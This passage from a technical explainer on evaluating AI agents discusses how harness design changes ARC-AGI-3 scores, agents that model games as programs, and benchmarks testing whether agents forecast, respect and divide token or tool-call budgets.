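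The best models now score close to the maximum with the adapter, so the benchmark can no longer rank them in that setup. It still separates them from each other on the Standard harness, and from other models. In September and October, for example, ARC Prize listed 10.1% for Grok 4.7, 5.8% for an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.4% for Meta's Muse Spark Open.

The competition is separate and runs without internet access, so entrants have to use models small enough to run locally. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize, for entries up to the end of June, to Tufa Labs, whose agent uses an open model with 27 billion parameters and runs Python code to inspect the game. The team found that hand-made tools hurt performance. The third-placed entrant reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores, which is another reason to keep the two sets separate.

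### How the harness changes the score

When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, it found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

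OpenAI then retained the model's reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The 7.8% on the leaderboard comes from the semi-private set, so comparing it with 38.3% would exaggerate the improvement.

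ARC Prize defended its standard set-up, which excludes provider-specific settings, as a way to keep comparisons fair, the news site The Decoder reported. By September the foundation was publishing scores with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the model's score on the semi-private set depends on them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
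|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, more reasoning effort per move raised the score by 24 points and cut the total cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, the model probably used much of the extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had already worked out. A model that explores well can therefore still score low on the Standard harness because it loses its memory. Similarly, GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors on Park and colleagues' grids once each prompt included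 a summary.

OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score and describes the benchmark as saturated. Many reports compare that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW acknowledges its own launch coverage did, but the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

A neutral harness is meant to show what the model contributes. Every model receives the same prompt and no tools, so a high score can't come from a strategy that a designer built in after studying the games. The foundation has good reason to worry about this, because a specially built harness greatly changed Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game but not on another. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

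Developers who tailor the harness can reply that nobody uses the model in its stripped-down form. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so deleting that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not built for. Identical settings may also affect some models more than others. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness but slightly behind it in the adapter column.

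The human baseline can help judge which additions are fair. The people who set it could remember their reasoning between moves, so a model compared with them should be able to do the same. The adapter therefore seems the better test of whether a model explores as efficiently as a person. Those people had no software for writing simulators or searching for routes, so a system with those tools may be an excellent product but isn't comparable to them.

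NVIDIA reported a result of this second kind for AVO, an agent system that stores memories between sessions and has a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. With Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 moves. NVIDIA cites ARC Prize's score of about 30% for the same model but warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning settings and the rest of the set-up also differed. The two scores also come from different sets of games. Zhao and colleagues' comparison implies that Opus 5 scores about 40.7% on the public games with the Standard harness, so the improvement on the same games is about 59 points, not 70.

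The score is also capped at 100%, so it cannot show differences in efficiency beyond that point. For example, VISTA, another system using Opus 5, needed 7,542 moves for the same levels, and AVO used about 12% fewer.

The clearest evidence of the harness effect comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI and Zeng et al. between them tested it in four harnesses on the public games at maximum effort.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | RHAE | Tested by |
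|---|---|---|
| Official, with reasoning deleted | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| Reasoning retained, history condensed | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool | 62.3% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Schema, built for unknown environments | 96.7% | Zeng and colleagues |

The tests come from two groups and may differ in other details, including run-to-run variation, so the individual steps are approximate. But the model's weights are the same in every row. Codex was not designed for these games, yet it brought a larger total gain than restoring the model's memory. Being able to run code and keep files evidently helps a lot in learning an unfamiliar game.

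### Agents that write a program of the game

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, has the agent express its beliefs about a game as a program, an approach known as program induction. The agent works in a cycle:

1. It writes a program that predicts what the grid will look like after each possible move.
2. The harness replays every past move through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong, so the agent can correct its rules.
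3. The agent chooses a target, which may be winning the level or reaching a position where it can test an uncertain rule. A search algorithm looks for a route to that target inside the program.
4. The harness carries out the moves one at a time and stops at the first result that the program did not predict.

Only the moves in the fourth step count towards the score. With Schema, Claude Fable 5 reached 99.2% on the public games and used 57% as many moves as the human baseline. It reached 58.7% in its ordinary coding tool.

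Zeng and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most moves. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 62.3% without the replay of past moves, 59.2% without the planning tools, and 58.8% with a prose description in place of the program. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from letting the agent finish its planned moves after a wrong prediction. In one level of LS20, for instance, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. It made another 42 moves after the first sign that something was wrong, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy.

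These results show that RHAE partly measures skills other than exploration, since two agents that understand a game equally well can take very different numbers of moves. On a later level of LS20, an agent without the planning tools had a program that matched all 252 recorded moves, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 moves, while the full system took 65.

Suppose a level takes people 20 moves, and the shortest possible solution is eight. Two agents each spend 14 moves learning the rules. The first then searches its program, finds the shortest route and finishes in 22 moves, for a score of 83%. The second plans less well and finishes in 30, for a score of 44%. They explored equally efficiently, but one score is almost twice the other. People needed at least eight of their 20 moves for the solution, so they spent at most 12 exploring. The first agent spent 14, so it may have explored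 less efficiently than people did and compensated by planning better.

A tester can reduce this problem by publishing the length of the shortest known solution beside the agent's total number of moves. The foundation already estimates how many moves people spend on learning by comparing this length with the best human first attempts. Nearly all the extra moves would be exploration if the agent searches a correct program, but for other agents they would also include clumsy play.

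Schema adds more than better planning. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where the player has only a few lives and can lose one by answering wrongly. At medium effort, Schema raised the number of games won from 11 to 19 out of 21 and cut the lives lost from 96 to 34. The drop in lost lives suggests that the agent made fewer serious mistakes while learning the rules, although better planning may have helped there too.

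A program that reproduces every past move can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a player who has seen walls only in column 7. The rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both fit every observation, but they predict different results at a wall anywhere else. If the agent adopts the wrong rule and its plans never take a box near another wall, it will never discover the mistake. A perfect match with the history is therefore no evidence that the agent has explored enough. A better check is whether it seeks out positions where the possible rules predict different results.

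The agent MEMENTO 3 writes its rules in plain language before turning them into code, so that it can record what is still uncertain and revise a rule without losing the reasons for it. It scored 100% on the public games with 44% as many moves as humans. An extended version keeps several programs that fit the history and chooses among them at random when it plans, so that one early mistake is less likely to determine where it explores for the rest of the game.

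Such programs let testers see what goal an agent has inferred. MEMENTO 3's program contains an explicit condition for completing a level, which a tester can compare with the real one. The tester could then easily identify an agent that knows the rules but has mistaken the goal, even though its score is zero.

A model may still use this method when a test withholds coding tools. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. It did much of what Schema does with external software within its reasoning. The Standard and adapter scores come from setups that differ partly in how much of that reasoning the model could keep.

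## Testing whether an agent can predict and respect a budget

*ARC-AGI-3* doesn't penalize thinking, but an agent with a real budget has to consider the cost of further work whenever it decides whether to continue. Suppose the repair agent has spent $30 on a bug whose repair is worth $50. The $30 is gone whatever it does next. If spending another $20 would give it a 60% chance of success, the expected value is $30, so it should continue. If finishing would cost $60, it should stop. If finishing would cost $20 but only $15 is left, it should ask for more money before spending the $15 on a repair it can't finish. The agent needs to estimate the remaining cost to tell these cases apart.

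Keeping to a budget takes three abilities, which a single score can easily confuse.

| Ability | In the repair agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the balance | It knows that $45 of the $200 is left | Ask for the balance |
| Forecasting the cost | It expects the bug to take another $15 to $25 | Compare the forecast with what the run goes on to spend |
| Changing behaviour | With $45 left, it reads two files instead of twenty | Change the budget and see whether spending changes |

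An agent that exceeds its budget may have lost track of how much it had used, misjudged how much the work would take, or known both and continued anyway. The harness can show the agent how much budget remains, but the agent, or extra software that makes decisions for it, has to estimate the work and decide when to stop.

### Forecasts before the start

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked models to forecast how many tokens they would use on problems from SWE-bench Verified. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate.

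Some of this error is unavoidable. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, its most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Human experts' difficulty ratings also predicted token use poorly. Of the tasks they expected to take a developer over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes an alternative to the agent's own forecast, which is to predict the token cost of a new coding task with a cheap probe.

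Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. The failed problems may instead have been longer, but either way, a forecast made at the start does little to help an agent that is already stuck.

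### Forecasts during a run

BAGEN, the test by Lin and colleagues, therefore asks for a new forecast at every turn:

1. The agent attempts the task without having to keep to a budget, and the tester records what each turn cost and whether the run succeeded.
2. For every turn except the last, the tester replays the run up to that point to the same model. The prompt includes the spending limit and the cost of each completed turn.
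3. The model gives a lower and an upper bound for the remaining cost, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the run can no longer succeed within the limit.
4. The tester compares the answer with what the recorded run went on to do.

Suppose a successful run has four turns, which use 300, 500, 700 and 300 tokens. After the second turn, the prompt states that the model has used 800 tokens, and the correct forecast for the remaining turns is 1,000. Because the prompt supplies the running total, the test measures whether the agent can forecast its token use, not whether it can keep count.

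Lin and colleagues collect the forecasts in a replay of the run rather than during the live run, because forecasting itself uses tokens. If the agent made its estimates while working, the tester could not separate the tokens used for the task from those used to predict them. Using a replay also prevents the request for a forecast from changing the agent's behaviour.

This design makes the test less realistic because the agent never acts on its forecasts, so the test can't show whether an agent that expects to run out of budget would start to spend less. The test also checks each forecast against a single recorded run. If the agent resumed twice from the same point, it might spend 600 tokens the first time and 1,500 the second, so a forecast of 1,000 would be sensible even though it matched neither run. A tester with enough money could continue each run several times and compare the forecast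 with the whole range of token counts.

### The three measures

The first measure, feasibility, is how well the model distinguishes runs that will succeed from runs that won't. Lin and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each answer, "feasible" and "impossible". For "impossible", this combines the share of the model's "impossible" predictions that are correct with the share of failing runs it identifies. They average the two scores, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

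The second measure is the F1 score for "impossible" alone. Lin and colleagues call it early failure detection, but the formula doesn't include time. Answering "impossible" early raises the score only because the model then gives the right answer on more turns.

The third measure applies to successful runs and scores the interval. If the true remaining cost is R and the model answers with the interval from L to H, the score is

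S = 1[L ≤ R ≤ H] × max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R)

The first factor is 1 if the interval contains the true cost and 0 otherwise. The second factor lowers the score as the interval widens. With 1,000 tokens truly remaining, some possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Contains 1,000? | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | Yes | 100 | 0.9 |
| 800 to 1,200 | Yes | 400 | 0.6 |
| 500 to 1,500 | Yes | 1,000 | 0 |
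| 700 to 990 | No | 290 | 0 |
| "Impossible" | | | 0 |

An interval that misses by ten tokens scores no better than one that misses by thousands. The score also doesn't reward caution. If the remaining cost is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens, the interval with the highest expected score is roughly 960 to 1,500, which misses 46% of the time. The agent is told to make the interval as tight as possible while still covering the true cost, but not how often it should succeed. A hit rate of 47% is therefore hard to judge, though it would clearly be poor if the agent had been told to aim for 90% confidence.

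### What BAGEN found

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with reasoning switched off or set low. Newer models have since replaced them at the frontier. The tests used four environments. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, had a limit of 2,500 tokens, and Search-R1, which requires combining facts from several searches, had a limit of 3,500. The other two were SWE-bench, which requires repairing code, and the warehouse simulation, which limits money, time and storage space together.

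The models that completed the most tasks were not always the best forecasters. On SWE-bench, Opus had the highest success rate (71.9%), but Gemini was best at judging feasibility. GPT-5.2 had the second-lowest success rate, but its predicted intervals contained the true cost most often (44.3% of the time).

Lin and colleagues summarise this as a correlation of about 0.35, but they describe it in one passage as the correlation between task success and interval hit rate, and in another as the correlation between task success and feasibility. The warehouse has no success rate, which leaves 15 combinations of model and environment. Across these, their published results give correlations of about 0.44 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. With so few points, the true relationship could be anything from none to fairly strong. The models also faced different forecasting problems, because each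 predicted its own runs. On Search-R1, for example, Opus finished in 1.8 turns on average and Qwen in 9.9. Having every model forecast the same set of runs would give a fairer ranking.

The evidence of optimism is stronger. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the intervals that missed were more often too low than too high, which agrees with the forecasts that Bai and colleagues collected before the start. A harness could at least partly correct a consistent bias by using a model's past errors to scale up its forecasts.

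Models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and the rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of this delay is reasonable, because a run with an even chance of success at the 60% mark is still feasible, but the test counts that answer as an error if the run later fails. Asking models for a probability of success would avoid this problem. Sokoban also allows a stricter check, because a box pushed into the wrong corner can never come out, and a program could identify the exact move that made the puzzle unsolvable.

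A simple baseline helps show whether a forecast reflects any understanding of the task. Lin and colleagues' baseline for the warehouse assumed that each remaining turn would use as much as the average turn so far. The models mostly beat this baseline at forecasting storage, especially early on, but the baseline was often about as good at forecasting money.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples from Sokoban raised its accuracy at predicting feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%, where guessing would give 50%. Its predicted cost intervals contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further reinforcement learning. Other versions reached over 90%, but only by giving intervals up to 2,000 tokens wide on a 2,500-token task. Models trained on one kind of task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

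### Stopping early

Even imperfect forecasts can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at $10 each and completes 60, and stopping early would save half of the $400 spent on failures but lose three successes. With no other tasks to do, stopping early is worthwhile only if those three successes are worth less than $200 in total. If similar tasks are waiting, the $200 saved would pay for 20 more attempts and produce about 12 more successes.

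The savings varied greatly between environments.

| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19.4% |
| Sokoban | 10.8% to 48.0% |
| SWE-bench | 7.0% to 50.7% |
| Warehouse | 41.9% to 90.9% |

The warehouse figures, which raise the overall result considerably, depend on an artificial feature of the test. Lin and colleagues gave half of the recorded runs a cash target or resource limits that those runs had failed to meet, and some of these were probably easy to recognise as hopeless. The SWE-bench figures are a better guide to practical use, although they come from only 18 to 40 failed runs per model. None of the savings account for the resources used to ask for a forecast at every turn.

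The drop in success rate is also a safer guide than the published false-alarm rates of 2.2% to 6.6%. Those rates are supposed to be shares of the forecasts made during successful runs, but the totals seem to include failed runs too, which would make false alarms look rarer than they were. For Qwen on Sokoban, the total is 1,038 forecasts, though Qwen had only nine successful runs there, of perhaps a dozen turns each.

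### Showing the agent its balance

A larger budget doesn't help an agent that would have stopped before using it. In the Google-led study *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a search agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro different limits on how often it could search the web and open pages. They didn't tell the agent about its budget. The questions came from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

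| Limit for each tool | Searches used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |

With a limit of 30, the agent ran out of searches on only 9% of the questions, so raising the limit to 100 could make little difference to an agent that did not know about it. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of budget awareness, but the table could equally mean that the agent gives up after about 14 searches.

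The paper's remedy, the Budget Tracker, adds a line after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 100 calls, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. With a limit of 10, Gemini with the tracker reached 12.8%, about the same as the plain agent with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. However, it cost more than the plain agent with the same limit of 10 (6.8 cents per question instead of 5.2), so part of the gain came from using more of the allowance.

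The effect was much larger in code repair. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Limit on tool calls | Solved without the tracker | Solved with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | Not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

Here, allowing 20 more calls raised the success rate of the agent that could not see its balance by 26 points. With a limit of 50, that agent used 46 calls on average, so many runs must have been close to the limit. The finding that extra budget doesn't help an agent that can't see its balance therefore holds only where the limit rarely stops the agent. At a limit of 50, the tracker raised the success rate by 18.6 points with almost the same number of calls. A likely reason is that an agent that can see how many calls remain finishes its repair in time, although Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

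This is better evidence for disclosing a budget than the small experiment by Nabi and colleagues, in which stating the limit worked no better than adding an unrelated sentence. But the tracker gives the agent detailed advice as well as its balance. For example, its prompt for search agents recommends running three to five varied searches at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains, and one narrowly focused search when less than 30% does. The coding agents received an adapted version. The gains could come from the balance, the advice or both, and separating their effects would require testing agents that receive only one of the two. Displaying a false balance would also help show whether agents use the number. If an agent with 40 calls left behaves the same whether the display shows 40 or 5, it isn't using it.

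Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a harness that makes more of these decisions for the agent. It has the model keep a plan that records how much of the budget each step uses, and check each proposed answer against every condition in the question. The model then uses the result and the remaining budget to decide whether to accept the answer, continue on the same path or start a new one. BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost twice the plain agent's 12.6% under the same limits. It also spent about $1.10 per question, compared with the plain agent's 10 cents, because it keeps starting new attempts until a budget runs out.

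BATS still did better in a fairer comparison, where the plain agent got the same resources and was run repeatedly, with its most common answer taken as final. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, BATS scored about 37% at 23 cents per question when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, while the plain agent needed repeated runs costing over 50 cents per question for a similar score. A high score for BATS is evidence that the whole system uses a budget well, but not that the model would do so in another harness.

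### Training agents to keep within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tried to train versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters to work within a budget. They used the phone and computer tasks of AppWorld and a simple grid game for training. Each attempt had a budget drawn at random from six values, and the agent saw how much was left after every turn. They trained separate models to manage steps, tool calls and tokens.

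They report two measures for each budget. Budget utility is the share of tasks the agent solves without exceeding the budget, and natural compliance is the share of runs that end within the budget when nothing forces them to. Neither is enough alone, because an agent that quits immediately has perfect compliance but solves nothing, and an agent that ignores its budget can have high utility if its tasks happen to need few steps. Compliance also rises as budgets grow, even if the agent's behavior stays the same. An agent that always takes 15 steps complies with every budget of 15 or more, so a tester should also check whether the number of steps changes with the stated budget.

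Before this training, these small models made poor use of the balance, even though the prompts also advised them how to conserve it. With 36 steps available, the larger one solved 37% of tasks within the budget and the smaller one 19%. With token budgets, the larger model exceeded its budget in more than half of its runs. Ordinary training on task success helped, but the resulting agent used about the same amount whatever its budget.

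Lamb and colleagues then compared ten rewards that take the budget into account. Two of the simplest show how the choice of reward affects what an agent learns.

| Outcome | Gate | Gate-Neg |
|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 |
| Success over budget | 0 | −1 |
| Failure over budget | 0 | −1 |

An agent that is about to run out of budget loses nothing by continuing under Gate, but does better to give up under Gate-Neg. Gate-Neg therefore produced some of the highest compliance, but its budget utility was on average 6.0 points below the best method, compared with 3.3 for Gate. The average gap was 7.6 points when training runs were cut off at the limit. Lamb and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more from runs that go over budget and earn nothing than from runs that stop at the limit. A more complex reward, which penalises both how often and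 how far the agent overspends, had the smallest average gap, at 2.9 points. Its lead over Gate is too small to rely on, because most methods had only one training run, and repeat runs of one method differed by around ten points at some budgets.

The trained agents did adapt to limits on steps. With a budget of 10 steps, the larger model made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32 steps. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step at every budget. The better methods also kept their advantage at budgets not used in training, on harder AppWorld tasks, and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks with a similar interface. When the budget limited tool calls, however, the number of calls depended mainly on the difficulty of the task and changed little with the budget.

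None of the methods stayed within budget every time, so a strict limit still needs a harness to enforce it. Testers should also record how each agent behaves without enforcement, because when the harness stops every run at the limit, all agents appear to respect the budget equally well.

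## Measuring how an agent divides one budget among several problems

An agent can stay within its budget and still spend most of it on the wrong problem. To measure this, a tester gives the agent several problems with one shared budget, then compares the agent's score with the score that a better division of the same budget would have achieved.

### The rule for an ideal split

Suppose the repair agent has 300 units of computation to divide between two bugs whose causes it must find. Allocating b₁ units to the first bug leaves an uncertainty of 4/b₁, and allocating b₂ units to the second leaves 1/b₂. Returns diminish, so the tenth unit allocated to a bug reduces the uncertainty far more than the hundredth. The agent's goal is to minimize the total uncertainty, 4/b₁ + 1/b₂.

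An equal split of 150 units each leaves a total of 0.0333. At that point, one more unit would reduce the first uncertainty by about 4/150² ≈ 0.00018 and the second by about 1/150² ≈ 0.00004, so the agent gains by moving a unit from the second bug to the first. It keeps gaining until the last unit spent on each bug achieves the same reduction:

4/b₁² = 1/b₂²

Taking square roots gives b₁ = 2b₂, so the agent should spend 200 units on the first bug and 100 on the second. The total uncertainty is then 0.03, and the last unit spent on each bug reduces it by 0.0001. Economists call this reduction the shadow price of the budget because it is how much one extra unit would reduce the total. The first bug starts with four times the uncertainty, but giving it four times the budget (240 units and 60) overcorrects and leaves a total of 0.0333, no better than the equal split.

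Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) find that very easy and very hard subtasks may both warrant little of the budget. Their method, Plan-and-Budget, divides a reasoning budget among the steps of one question. It assumes that after b units of work, uncertainty falls to c/b^β, where c is the starting uncertainty and β sets how quickly extra work reduces it. With a shadow price of λ, the equal-return rule then gives b = (βc/λ)^(1/(1+β)). For c = 4 and λ = 0.0001, a bug with β = 1 should get 200 units, as in the example. An easy bug with β = 5 should get about 8, because almost no uncertainty remains after 8 units. A very hard bug with β = 0.001 should get about 40, because further work hardly helps.

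The equal-return rule needs a correction when a problem yields nothing until the agent has spent a minimum amount. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, sampled many answers from a small mathematics model and found that short answers to a problem nearly always failed, accuracy rose steeply beyond a certain length, and after that extra length helped little or did harm. If a bug needs 250 units before the agent makes any progress, 100 units spent on it are wasted. The agent has to compare giving such a bug enough units to make progress with giving it none, and apply the equal-return rule only to the bugs it decides to work on.

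### How R³-Bench works

R³-Bench, released in August 2026, tests whether models make such choices well. Wang and colleagues follow this procedure:

1. They build 50 contests in each of three domains: mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. A contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. Difficulty here means how much text three reference models needed to solve a problem, and the prompt does not reveal it.
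2. They let each model work through the contests without a budget and record its average use. In the tool-free setting they count output tokens. In the agentic setting they count actions that compute something, such as compiling or running a program. Writing a file is free, and so is reasoning.
3. They set the contest budget at 20% or 80% of the model's own natural use, tell the model what it is, and run each contest five times.
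4. They give the model each problem alone, five times at each of five budgets, from 5% to 80% of its natural use for a whole contest. This gives a success rate for every problem at every budget.
5. From these rates, they calculate the highest expected score that any division of the contest budget would allow. This is the oracle.

Step 4 accounts for most of the cost, since 900 problems with 25 runs each require 22,500 runs per model in each setting.

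The calculation in step 5 is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited space. The example below has three problems and six units of budget.

| Problem | Success rates at each budget |
|---|---|
| A | 90% for 1 unit |
| B | 50% for 2 units, 80% for 4 units |
| C | 30% for 4 units, 60% for 6 units |

The oracle spends one unit on A and four on B and expects 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 correct answers. It leaves the sixth unit unspent because no option can use it. Funding A and C would give 1.2, and funding B and C would give 0.8. An equal split gives each problem two units, for an expected 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4 correct answers. If the agent averages 1.2 correct answers, its gap is 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5, and its gap ratio, the gap divided by the oracle's score, is 0.5/1.7, or 29%. In the real benchmark, a program checks all 46,656 ways of assigning one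 of the five budgets, or nothing, to each of six problems.

The gap ratio compares a model only with itself, so a low ratio does not mean a high score. In tool-free mathematics at the larger budget, GPT-5.5 had a gap ratio of 10.0% and solved 2.52 problems per contest, while Qwen3.7-Max had a ratio of 14.6% and solved 4.32. Contest scores also cannot be used to rank models by efficiency, because budgets differ with how much each model writes. For six mathematics problems at the smaller budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 19,161 tokens and GPT-5.5 had 229.

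### The size of the gaps

The table averages the published gap ratios over the three domains for the six main models.

| Model | Tool-free, 20% budget | Tool-free, 80% budget | Agentic, 20% budget | Agentic, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.9% | 31.2% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 29.3% | 22.6% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 34.5% | 22.3% | 19.3% |
| Hy-3 | 41.9% | 22.8% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
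| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 23.1% | 31.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 26.0% | 13.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with reasoning switched off.

The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and domain, and tied in the other. This is unsurprising, because the oracle picks the best option in hindsight and would beat almost any real run. The size of the gap is more informative. Without tools, models solved an average of 1.16 fewer of the six problems in each contest than the oracle did.

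The agentic gaps are mostly smaller, partly because the agents had less to decide. At the smaller budget, Claude Opus 4.8 had one action for six mathematics problems and averaged 4.46 correct answers, the same as the oracle. If every problem had required at least one action, the oracle could have attempted only one, so some of the single-problem budgets must have been rounded down to zero. Opus was solving most of these problems by reasoning, which doesn't count against the budget in this setting. GPT-5.5 had two actions for six programming problems and averaged 1.92 correct answers, against an expected 2.00 for its oracle. That is a gap ratio of 4%, but with only two actions to divide, it is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would divide a larger budget.

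Programming gives a better test for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Hy-3, which had seven or eight actions at the smaller budget. Their gap ratios there were 47%, 48% and 67%. A shortage of actions cannot explain why Hy-3's mathematics score fell from 1.80 to 1.56 when its budget rose from two actions to seven. Without tools, it scored 3.72 at the larger budget.

### How far to trust the oracle

The oracle uses results from 25 earlier runs, which show which problems the model can solve and how much budget each one takes. An agent must spend some of its budget to find this out, or forecast from the problem statement how much a problem will take. Part of the gap therefore comes from the oracle's extra information. A fairer reference would use only data on how success rises with budget for a typical easy, medium or hard problem.

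Chance also inflates the oracle's score. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is 50% at two different budgets. With five runs at each, the observed rates might be 40% and 80%, and an oracle with room for either budget will choose the one with 80%. On average, the better of the two observed rates is 62%. Six such problems would add about 0.7 correct answers to the oracle's score, while the average tool-free gap at the larger budget is only 1.10. The true inflation is probably smaller, because it shrinks for problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. A tester could remove it by using three of the five runs to choose the division and the other two to score it.

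Other features make the oracle's score too low. The oracle counts each run as using its full limit, even if the run finished early, and is limited to a choice of five budgets. Wang and colleagues therefore say that it is not an upper bound on what the model could score. They describe the gap as room for improvement suggested by earlier runs, which a real contest might not reproduce. They acknowledge the sampling error from five runs, but not that choosing the maximum biases the oracle's score upwards.

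Scoring below an equal split would be stronger evidence of bad allocation, since an equal split needs no hindsight. Wang and colleagues report such cases in the tool-free setting at the larger budget, but they give the number as three of the six models in the abstract and name four in the results section (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8). Their tables omit the equal-split scores, so readers can't use them to check which count is right.

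The equal split in R³-Bench also relies on hindsight, which makes it look better than it would be in practice. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if any of its 25 runs succeeded using no more than one-sixth of the contest budget, so one lucky success earns a full point. In the worked example, the equal split earned the average success rate for each share instead. The existing data allow a fairer comparison. Six problems at 10% of natural use each would take 60%, which fits within the larger budget, so the average success rate at 10% shows what a real equal split could achieve.

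The models might also have done worse in contests because the prompt was longer. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. Scores were 1.1 percentage points lower on average than when the models saw the problem alone. The largest drop was 8.3 points, for Qwen3.7-Max in agentic programming, so the longer prompt may explain some of the gap there but not most of the gaps elsewhere.

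### Why models missed problems they could solve

For each problem that the oracle funded but the model missed, human annotators chose one main cause. The table gives the leading causes.

| Model | 20% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Incomplete or badly formatted answer (27%), misread tool output (24%) | Stopped after partial progress (67%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Started too late (40%) | Started too late (43%) |
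| GLM-5.2 | Spent the budget on other problems (42%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| Hy-3 | Spent the budget on other problems (95%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Spent the budget on other problems (66%) | Stopped after partial progress (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spent the budget on other problems (59%) | Four causes tied at 25% each |

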